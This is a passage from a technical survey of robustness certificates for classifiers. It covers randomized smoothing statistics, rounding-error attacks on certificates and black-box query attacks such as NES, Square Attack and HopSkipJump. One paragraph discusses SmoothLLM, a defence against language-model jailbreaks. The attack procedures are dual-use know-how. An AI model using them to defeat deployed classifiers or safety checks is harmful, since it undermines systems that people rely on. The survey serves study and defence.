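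The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling. But it lacks the exact confidence level of the binomial bound. The estimate is unbiased only if the small random steps explore each region perfectly, which a finite number of steps doesn't ensure. Any violation the method finds is real, but a result of zero is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that there are no violations.

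Webb and colleagues warn against relying on the failure rate when there is an effective adversary. The nearest adversarial example may lie in a region whose probability is below the chosen minimum, or even zero. They recommend the method for failures that arise by chance, and for networks too large to verify.

### Training for most perturbations

A classifier can also be trained for this weaker goal. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier as robust at an input if it is right on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. With ρ = 0.01, it may fail on up to one perturbation in a hundred. The training algorithm samples perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) over the worst ones.

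The paper proves that a classifier can meet this goal with little loss of accuracy in a simple model with two Gaussian classes and linear classifiers. For any fixed ρ above zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* as the number of input values *d* grows. At ρ = 0, where the classifier must withstand every perturbation, the loss doesn't shrink.

The geometry of high dimensions explains the difference. In a 3,072-dimensional ball, 99% of random points lie less than about 4% of the radius from the centre, measured along any given direction. A linear classifier therefore withstands 99% of random perturbations if its boundary is 4% of the radius away from the image. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary can use the full radius, which is 24 times that distance.

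Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same gap. The random perturbations were uniform within an ℓ∞ distance of 8 brightness levels, and the attack followed gradients within the same limit.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Images robust to 99% of random perturbations (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On adversarial examples | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
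| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The new method had the best result against random perturbations and kept nearly all the clean accuracy, but the attack broke it almost completely. On the MNIST handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was 26%, compared with 94% for training on adversarial examples. Robey and colleagues did not claim the method was secure at these settings, and they show that a smaller ρ raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

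### Limits on the average distortion

Other guarantees hold for any distribution the attacker chooses within a set distance of the original data distribution. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If an attacker changes each photograph in a data set and movement is measured by ℓ2 distance, the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered data is at most the average distortion. An attacker limited to an average distortion of 0.1 could change one photograph in ten by 1.0 and leave the others alone.

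Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the average loss that any such attacker can cause. They use the squared distance as the cost *c*. For a budget *b* and any price γ ≥ 0, the worst average loss is at most

$$\gamma b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\}+\text{error}.$$

The sum runs over *n* training examples. In each term, the attacker moves an example *zᵢ* to the point *z* that maximises the loss ℓ minus γ times the transport cost of the move. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this objective has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the maximum. ReLU networks don't have a smooth loss, and the maximisation is NP-hard for them.

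The error term accounts for using a finite sample in place of the whole population. It grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. They left it out when they plotted their certificates against the measured losses, so the close match they report doesn't show that the complete bound is useful for real networks.

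Averaging over Gaussian noise makes any bounded loss smooth, so smoothing removes the restriction to smooth networks. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to extend the method to ReLU networks. It bounds the average loss because an ordinary smoothing certificate can hold for a wrong prediction as well as a right one.

They also prove that smoothing doesn't increase the worst average loss. However, their budget limits the distance between the original data and the attacked data after the defender has added noise. The noise uses up part of that budget, leaving less for the attacker. The theorem therefore doesn't show that smoothing helps against an attacker whose own distortion budget stays the same.

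Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by limiting only the attacker's changes. Their model adds Gaussian noise to each input once and returns the class that *f* gives to that single copy. If the average distortion is at most *b*, the attack can lower the model's accuracy by at most

$$\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{b}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=2\Phi\left(\frac{b}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

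For a single photograph, this expression is the total variation distance between the noise around the original and the noise around the changed version, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any outcome. The expression grows ever more slowly as *b* increases, so its average over many photographs is no larger than its value at the average distortion. An attacker therefore cannot exceed the bound by concentrating the budget on vulnerable photographs.

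With σ = 0.25, an average distortion of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. A model that classifies 80% of single noisy copies correctly would keep at least 64% accuracy, whatever method the attacker used. At an average distortion of 0.58, the bound allows a loss of 76 points, so the same model would be guaranteed only 4% accuracy.

The certificate takes little compute because one set of samples is enough for the whole data distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved similar bounds for changes of colour and brightness, and in their experiments with these changes on CIFAR-10, they certified the accuracy with 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds.

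The bound is on accuracy averaged over the noise, so it doesn't guarantee any single prediction and covers only one attempt per input. If the model is right on 99% of noisy copies of a photograph, an attacker who submits the unchanged photograph 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

### Certificates that may be wrong for some inputs

The one-run proxy test of Zargarbashi and colleagues approves or rejects individual predictions, but it limits false approvals only on average. An attacker can change the prediction and still get the proxy's approval on at most a chosen share of all inputs, usually 5%. This guarantee assumes that the attacker does not influence which clean inputs arrive.

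The proxy adds noise to the input once and approves the network's prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. The defender then picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that the full certificate rejects, since only those can be falsely approved.

This calibration uses clean images, while the guarantee has to hold for attacked ones. The defender therefore applies the worst-case smoothing theorem to the approval rate itself and, for a radius *r*, calibrates to a stricter limit of

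$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

With σ = 0.5, the limit falls from 5% to 1.6% at a radius of 0.25 and to 0.41% at a radius of 0.5. The stricter limits also require more calibration images, at least 62 and 244 respectively. With fewer, the proxy rejects everything.

The proxy takes one run, but choosing the class still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. A defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a photograph. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this combination takes 829 runs on average and approves 72% of the photographs.

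An average error rate of 5% can include much higher rates for some groups of images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 2.8% of all images passed the proxy but not the full certificate. These false approvals made up 6% of the proxy's approvals overall, 12% for deer and 4% for ships. They were concentrated among images scoring just above the threshold, and only 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of images were false approvals. The error rate also depends on the calibration images, and an unlucky set can push it above the limit.

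False approvals can make up a very large share of all approvals when the proxy approves few inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a news topic classifier against inserted words. For five insertions, the proxy approved 4.5% of the texts, but the full certificate had rejected nearly three quarters of those, or 3.3% of all texts. The 5% guarantee still held. Some of the disputed approvals may have been sound, because the full certificate covered deletions and substitutions as well as insertions.

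### Language models

For language models, a probabilistic guarantee can depend on an assumption about the attacks. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least *k* characters of its adversarial part have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success rates declined gradually, so they assume only that the jailbreak then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. From ε, the length of the prompt and the number of copies, they calculate a lower bound on the probability that the vote stops the jailbreak. They estimate ε from known attacks on two seven-billion-parameter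 models, and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes within a run. A new kind of attack would need a new estimate. Even for known attacks, ε must hold for each prompt separately, whereas the measured success rate is an average over prompts. If one jailbreak in twenty survived every change and the rest always failed, the average success rate would be 5%, but the vote would always fail on that one prompt, however many copies the defender used.

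## How certificates fail in practice through finite samples and rounding errors

A deployed system can only approximate the smoothed classifier *g*. It uses two procedures, which Cohen and colleagues named CERTIFY and PREDICT. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, and PREDICT returns only a class. Both use a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so either can be wrong by chance. Both also round their results, while the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

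### How CERTIFY computes a radius

For the fire engine photograph, CERTIFY starts by running *f* on 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class, "fire engine", as its guess. It then sets these results aside, runs *f* on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get the guessed class. Suppose the count is 99,000. The observed share is 99%, but the true top-class probability could be slightly lower. CERTIFY therefore uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a method from 1934. For a count of *k* out of *n*, it is

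$$\underline{p_A}=\inf\{p:\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\ge k]>\alpha\},$$

the smallest probability at which a count this high would still have a chance of more than α. With α = 0.001, the bound here is 0.989. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), computed from the bound. At σ = 0.25, this gives 0.57 instead of the 0.58 that an exact p_A of 0.99 would give. If the bound is one half or less, CERTIFY abstains.

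The fresh copies prevent a selection bias, because the class that leads in a sample leads partly by luck. If *f* chose at random among 1,000 classes, the leader among 100 copies would typically have two votes, or 2%, which is 20 times its true share of 0.1%. A wrong guess does little harm, because a class that *g* doesn't return has a true probability of at most one half. Its lower bound will exceed one half with a probability of at most α, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same recipe to certify perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising known images.

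In CERTIFY, α limits the chance that a single run returns a false certificate, meaning a radius within which some perturbation changes *g*'s prediction. An attacker who tries a million perturbations inside the radius doesn't increase this chance, because it depends only on the noisy copies of the input that CERTIFY drew.

Running CERTIFY repeatedly increases the risk of a false certificate. If each run fails with probability at most α = 0.001, running it ten times on one photograph and keeping the largest radius can raise the failure probability to 1%. Running it once on each of 10,000 test images can produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy, and found that correcting for these errors made a negligible difference when α was small.

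### The largest radius that n copies can certify

The best possible result is that all *n* copies get the same class. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = α, so the radius can't exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

This limit applies even to a classifier whose true radius is infinite because it returns "fire engine" for every input. The table gives the limit for α = 0.001, along with the radius when 99% of the copies get the top class.

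| Noisy copies *n* | Largest radius in units of σ | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.25 with 99% of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Raising the limit, R_max, to 5σ would take about 24 million copies. With 100,000 copies, accepting a failure probability of 5% instead of 0.1% raises it only from 3.81σ to 4.01σ. Because of this limit, graphs of certified accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero at R_max.

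Sampling too few noisy copies of an input shrinks the certified radius but doesn't make the certificate more likely to be false. If an attack finds no adversarial example just beyond a radius computed from 100 copies, the sample may have been too small to certify a larger one.

### How PREDICT chooses a class

PREDICT is for everyday queries and needs far fewer copies. It runs *f* on *n* noisy copies and compares the counts of the two leading classes. It then computes how likely a gap at least this large would be if the two classes were equally probable. PREDICT returns the leading class if that probability is at most α and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two classes receiving votes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes.

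Here α is an upper bound on the chance that one call returns a class other than *g*'s. The bound holds for every input, including one an attacker has prepared, as long as the system draws fresh noise for each call.

A plain majority vote doesn't limit the probability of returning the wrong class. If the true probability of a class is 0.55, a vote over 100 noisy copies gives the other class a majority about 13% of the time. In the same case, PREDICT would return the wrong class in about eight calls per million, but it would abstain in 99% of calls.

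For the fire engine, with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the theorem guarantees that "fire engine" keeps at least 55% of the vote at a distance of 0.55. The figures below assume the worst classifier the theorem allows and 100 copies per call.

| Distance from the photograph | Share of votes for "fire engine" | Plain vote gives the wrong class | PREDICT gives the wrong class | PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
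| 0.40 | 77% | practically never | practically never | 1% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 0.3% | practically never | 78% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 13% | 0.0008% | 99% |
| 0.57 | 52% | 32% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

*g* returns "fire engine" at all four distances, so none of these wrong answers contradicts the certificate.

### Repeated queries and one-off wrong answers

A sampling attack calls the model thousands of times, while α limits the chance of a wrong answer in a single call. With α = 0.001, 2,000 calls to PREDICT may give up to two wrong answers on average, and the chance of at least one may be as high as 86%, even if *g* has no adversarial example near the input. The actual numbers are usually much lower. With 100 copies and two classes, the error rate is at most 0.044%, and it gets that high only where the vote is almost tied. At a distance of 0.55 from the fire engine, 2,000 calls would give 0.015 wrong answers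 on average, compared with about 270 for a plain majority vote.

These one-off errors come from the noise drawn for a particular call. If the attacker submits the same photograph again, the system will usually return the right class or abstain. At a true adversarial example, *g* itself returns the wrong class, so that class keeps getting the most votes. An adversarial example for a randomized classifier therefore has to be an input that it gets wrong repeatedly.

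A tester can check whether *g* has changed its prediction at a candidate by running *f* on fresh noisy copies and computing a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the wrong class. If the bound is above one half, *g* has changed its prediction, apart from the small chance α that the bound is too high. The attack's original votes can't count as evidence, because the attack used them to select the candidate. A tester who checks 2,000 candidates also has to divide α by 2,000 for each check, or some will probably pass by chance.

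A single wrong answer can still do damage, for example if it unlocks a door. The defender can limit queries or lower α. Lowering α to one in a million would raise the votes PREDICT needs from 67 to 75 out of 100, so it would abstain more often.

### Forced abstentions

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius, by finding a perturbation that lowers the vote for the correct class to just over one half. The smoothed classifier *g* still returns the right class there, so the certificate holds, but the user rarely gets an answer.

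Abstentions are much rarer on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A high abstention rate may therefore indicate an attack, although photographs that are hard for *f* to classify cause abstentions too.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct class keeps a clear lead. The proof of the theorem already shows how the vote falls with distance. It stays above a chosen share *q* within a distance of

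$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

With 100 copies, PREDICT returns the right class at least 99.9% of the time if the true share is 80%. For the fire engine, the share is guaranteed to be at least that high within a distance of 0.37. With 10,000 copies, a share of about 53% is enough, and this is guaranteed within a distance of 0.56. The larger sample therefore removes most of the range of distances at which an attacker could force PREDICT to abstain, but each query takes a hundred times as much computation.

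### Better use of the failure probability

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than it needs to be. A count out of 100 has only 101 possible values, so the bound does too, and its largest value is 0.933. If the true p_A is higher than that, the bound can't exceed it, so the actual failure probability is zero instead of the permitted 0.001.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, to move the bound to a random point between the values for neighbouring counts. This raises the bound's failure probability to exactly α, the maximum allowed, and Voráček proves that no valid bound can be tighter. The gain is largest when almost every noisy copy gets the same class.

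If all *n* copies get the same class, the formula gives a bound of (α/*W*)^(1/*n*). For *W* = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this raises the largest radius from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ. If *W* falls below 0.001, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. A single certificate can therefore be absurd even though the method's failure probability is at most α. The defender must draw *W* only once, since anyone who can redraw it can keep doing so until the radius is large.

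Voráček also addresses the fixed sample size. The standard bound is valid only if the defender chooses *n* in advance. If 100,000 copies turn out to be slightly too few to certify the radius the defender needs, the defender can't draw more and test again, because the first test already used the full allowed error probability α. Checking after every few copies and stopping at the first success is also invalid.

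A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every copy, with a probability of at least 1 − α that every interval contains the true probability. The defender can check at any time and stop once the answer is clear. One construction updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. It allots an error probability of α/(*k*(*k* + 1)) to the *k*-th update, so the total never exceeds α.

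The other construction is based on betting. For each possible value of p_A, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether the next copy will get the top class, at odds that are fair if that value is correct. With fair odds, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000, so the method rules out any value at which this happens. The remaining values form the interval, and computing it takes only one sequence of bets.

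Voráček measured the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at a chosen radius. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, tries up to four fixed sample sizes and splits α equally among them.

| Method | Copies at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.25 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Updates at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
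| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

These sample counts are all far below the usual 100,000 because most images are clearly above or below the threshold. The guarantee is the same as before, but the method tests one chosen radius instead of finding the largest one.

Using the runner-up's actual share of the votes can also give a larger radius. CERTIFY assigns the runner-up all the votes that the top class doesn't get. If the top class has 60% and no other class has more than 5%, this gives a radius of 0.25σ, while using the runner-up's true share gives 0.95σ. The larger radius also requires an upper bound for every competing class, so α has to be split among several bounds. When Khilji and colleagues recalculated the certificates of the AuditVotes defence, they reserved half of α for the top class and half for all its competitors together. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*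 (2025) groups the classes so that the intervals have exact coverage.

### A valid bound on the wrong probability

Careful statistics can't make a certificate valid if the system estimates a different quantity from the one in the theorem. In AuditVotes, for example, drawing more copies would only estimate the wrong share of votes more precisely.

The 2026 method of Lin and colleagues, called Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, raises the same concern. It replaces thousands of runs of the network with one run and a series of approximations:

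1. It runs the network once on the unaltered image and computes how the features before the last layer would change under a very small perturbation.
2. It assumes that the features change in proportion to the perturbation, however large, and treats the last layer's weights as random too. From this it derives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores.
3. It replaces that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
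4. It draws up to 100,000 such lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count.

Sampling from the Dirichlet distribution takes very little time. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi with a smaller network, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

The confidence bound covers only the sampling in step 4. It limits the error in estimating a probability under the Dirichlet distribution, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs the probability that *f* returns the class under real noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian in step 2 when the scores vary little. However, their bound on the difference contains a constant that they don't compute for the networks they test, and they don't reduce p_A to allow for the difference. If the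 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, were only 0.001, the probability under the Gaussian could be as low as 0.9973 when the estimate is 0.999. At σ = 0.5, that would reduce the radius from 1.55 to 1.39.

The proof also doesn't cover the error in step 2. The proportional approximation is reliable for small perturbations, but with σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the approximation fails at that scale. On CIFAR-10, the method's reported accuracy at radius zero is 85.4%, while ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise reaches 8.4%. The results of the two methods also don't match on ImageNet.

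The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the approximation, which nobody has bounded for these networks. The method also takes its predicted class from the single run without noise, so the smoothing theorem doesn't describe the classifier an attacker would face. Running the ordinary CERTIFY on some of the same images would show how often the approximate radius is larger than the one that sampling supports.

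### Rounding errors in the radius

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision about sixteen. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store, so a computed radius may be slightly larger than the true one.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples in this gap. Their attacker knows the classifier and its certificate. The attack finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, moves the input by the stated radius in that direction, and then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits. It succeeds if the prediction changes and the computed length of the perturbation does not exceed the stated radius.

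Rounding can also make the perturbation look shorter than it is, so Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on linear classifiers with a guaranteed upper limit on the length. The last column shows the results.

| Certificate | Classifier | Successful attacks | With a guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact formula | linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
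| Conservative bounds (β-CROWN) | very small network | 2.6% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver | small network, ordinary training | 15.8% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 copies, σ = 7 | small network | 21.1% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing, 10,000 copies, σ = 7 | small network | 4.8% | not tested |

The linear cases with a guaranteed length are clear violations, because these certificates are deterministic and should never fail. The rate for random linear classifiers is about 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. The violations are usually tiny. In one example, the stated radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation was shorter by one unit in the thirteenth decimal place.

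Subtracting a small safety margin would stop most such attacks, but no fixed margin is always enough. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with very large inputs for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. It rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step, then reports the lower limit of the radius. With interval arithmetic, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. They didn't test it on neural networks or on smoothing.

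The smoothing results are much weaker evidence of a rounding failure. The attack looked for a perturbation that fooled the base classifier *f*, then submitted 1,000 nearly identical versions of it to a plain majority vote and counted a single wrong result as a success. If *f* had a 63% chance of returning the correct class under noise, a majority vote over 100 noisy copies would be wrong 0.3% of the time, but the chance of at least one wrong result in 1,000 votes would be 97%, even though the smoothed classifier *g* would be correct on every version.

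The effect of sample size also suggests that the attack succeeded because of chance rather than rounding errors. At every noise level, its success rate fell when the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000, for example from 8.8% to 0.4% at σ = 3. More copies make a vote more reliable but don't reduce rounding errors. They also tend to increase the stated radius, which should have made the attack easier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their success rate relates to the certificate's failure probability.

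### Rounding errors in the noise

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, couldn't reproduce the attack on smoothing. They suggest it may have succeeded because of the plain majority vote and the repeated tries. But they found a more serious rounding problem in the step that adds the noise.

When a computer adds noise to a colour value of 210/255 (about 0.82) and the result is close to zero, that result can only be a multiple of the spacing between stored numbers near 0.82. If the original value is zero, the result can fall between those multiples, because the computer stores numbers near zero with much finer spacing. The last digits of a noisy value therefore contain information about the original value.

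Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line classifier that exploits rounding errors. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. With σ = 0.5, it returned class 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of zero. The standard calculation certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier returns the other class at zero, which is 0.82 away. With 100,000 copies, 46% is too far below half to be a chance result, so zero is a true adversarial example inside the certified radius.

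The theorem fails in floating-point arithmetic because its proof relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies around the original and the changed input. In exact arithmetic, any noisy copy of one input could also have come from the other, but rounding makes some values reachable from only one of them.

This effect is small for one colour value but grows quickly with the number of values. Voráček and Hein found that for most colour values, a change of at most two brightness levels makes at least 1% of the original noisy results impossible. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image could also be a noisy copy of the changed image is about 0.99^1536, or two in ten million. The vote at one image then gives almost no information about the vote at the other, unless *f* ignores the last digits.

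They used this to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they merged into two classes. Smoothing certifies the correct class at radius 3 for every image. Yet each image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.97, made by shifting one colour value by 240 brightness levels, up for one class and down for the other, and lowering all the rest by one level. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get excellent certificates on a known test set, while the product behaves like the ordinary network on all other images.

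Interval arithmetic on the final radius wouldn't prevent this, because the error arises before *f* receives the noisy copy. Rounding each value coarsely after adding the noise would remove most of the information in the last digits, but Voráček and Hein estimate that about 14% of noisy ImageNet copies would still contain a value so close to a rounding threshold that a tiny error could change how it is rounded. The software that generates Gaussian noise also has rounding errors.

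Their repair avoids floating-point addition. It treats rounding to whole brightness levels as part of the base classifier, which the theorem allows because *f* can be any function. The rounded noisy value then has a limited number of possible results, and the probability of each is an area under the bell curve. The defender computes these probabilities once with high-precision arithmetic, then uses 64-bit random integers to draw the rounded noise directly. In the rare case that an integer falls exactly on a threshold, the defender counts the copy as a vote against the certified class. The only remaining assumption about the noise is that the random bits are fair, and Voráček and Hein suggest generating them with a cryptographically secure generator.

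With this procedure, the one-line classifier gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the adversarial example at 0.82. The adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier also lie outside the new radii. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the old and new procedures differed by at most one percentage point, or five images in 500. These results give no sign that normal training produces networks that exploit the last digits, but a defender can't rule it out without the new procedure.

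The repair adds little computing time if the defender draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure and 31.7 with new noise for each image. Reuse is valid for a fixed test set, although errors on different images are no longer independent. Reuse isn't safe for images from an attacker who could learn the noise.

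## Sampling attacks and defences that add noise without a certificate

Computing a smoothing certificate requires running the model on thousands of noisy copies of each input. Some defenders use less computation by adding noise once per query, without taking a vote or computing a radius. They aim to disrupt the attacker's search, because a sampling attack can improve its candidates only if it can tell from the model's outputs which ones came closer to succeeding. How well this works depends on how the attack uses those outputs.

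### Estimating a gradient from Gaussian samples

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general method for optimising a function without access to its gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned it into a score-based attack. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify the fire engine as a toaster. One round of the attack has four steps:

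1. Draw a random direction *u*, with one Gaussian number for each colour value, and submit two photographs, *x* + *su* and *x* − *su*, where *s* is the search noise.
2. Subtract the second "toaster" score from the first, and multiply *u* by the difference. If the scores are 0.023 and 0.018, the direction gets a small positive weight.
3. Repeat this for *n* directions and average the results.
4. Move each colour value by a small fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the average, and clip the result to the allowed distance from the original.

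The average in step 3 is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2ns}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\big[P(x+su_i)-P(x-su_i)\big],$$

where *P* is the "toaster" score. For small *s*, each difference is proportional to the gradient's component along *uᵢ*, so useful directions get large weights and the rest mostly cancel out.

A single estimate is poor. If *P* is roughly linear near the photograph, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(*n*/(*n* + *d*)), where *d* is the number of colour values. With 50 pairs of queries and 150,528 values, the cosine is 0.018, an angle of 89 degrees. This cosine is still about seven times larger than a random direction would typically give, and the small gains add up over many rounds.

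Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Earlier methods based on substitute networks or on changing one coordinate at a time needed millions of queries.

They also built a label-only version, which has to create its own score. The attacker adds random noise to a candidate many times and uses the number of times the model returns "toaster" as the score. A candidate deep inside the "toaster" region keeps that label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it. Like a smoothing defender, the attacker estimates a class probability under random noise, but the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian. This attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

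### Random search with squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of gradient estimates. It makes a random change to the input, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. It stops when the prediction changes or the queries run out.

In the ℓ∞ version, the attack starts by covering the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting a colour up or down by the full permitted amount. Each proposal then picks a square at a random position and resets every colour channel inside it to one of those two extremes. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If they start at 5% of the area of a 224 × 224 photograph, the side falls from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.

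The ℓ2 version limits the total distance, so a change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. The attack therefore picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the distance this frees to strengthen the perturbation in the other. Before clipping to valid colours, every candidate lies at the full permitted distance from the original.

The attack only compares scores, so it can succeed against models whose gradients are useless, for example because the defence contains a step that gradients can't pass through. In tests on ImageNet by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it needed on average between a third and a half as many queries as the best previous ℓ∞ attack.

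### Searching along the decision boundary

A label-only attacker learns nothing from a query if every nearby image gets the same label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore places its queries at the decision boundary, where nearby images get different labels.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, says the attack first adds random noise to the photograph until the predicted class changes. A binary search then finds the boundary on the straight line between the noisy photograph and the original. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow a distance of 100 to about 0.1.

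At the boundary point *x_t*, the attack draws *B* random directions *u_b* of length 1 and tests a point a small distance *h* away in each. It estimates the direction that leads deeper into the wrong class as

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+hu_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is +1 if the model returns a wrong class and −1 if it returns "fire engine". The attack takes a step in this direction, then uses another binary search to return to the boundary at a point that is usually closer to the original. An earlier method, the Boundary Attack, also moved along the boundary by random steps, but discarded every step that landed on the wrong side. HopSkipJump uses those answers too.

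Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate points in the right direction on average as *h* shrinks, if the boundary is smooth. They also prove that a version with exact gradients converges to a point where the line to the original photograph meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest adversarial example has this property, but more distant ones can have it too, so the distance the attack finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one.

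### Learning a distribution with NATTACK

NES, Square and HopSkipJump all improve a single candidate. NATTACK, which Li, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name, looks for a whole distribution whose samples the model is likely to misclassify. Its objective is the average loss over that distribution:

$$J(\theta)=\int L(x')\,\pi_S(x'\mid\theta)\,dx'.$$

*S* is the set of images within the permitted distance of the original, and π_S is a distribution over *S* with parameters θ. The loss *L* is positive when the model classifies an image correctly and zero when it doesn't. A distribution with a low average loss therefore produces many adversarial examples.

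To draw a candidate, NATTACK starts with a Gaussian vector *z* = μ + *s*ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. It enlarges *z* to the size of the photograph if necessary, and uses a hyperbolic tangent to squeeze every number into the range from 0 to 1. It then moves the result into the permitted set. For an ℓ2 limit τ, it replaces the difference δ between the candidate and the original by

$$\delta'=\delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\delta\|}\right),$$

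which shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. For an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each colour value separately.

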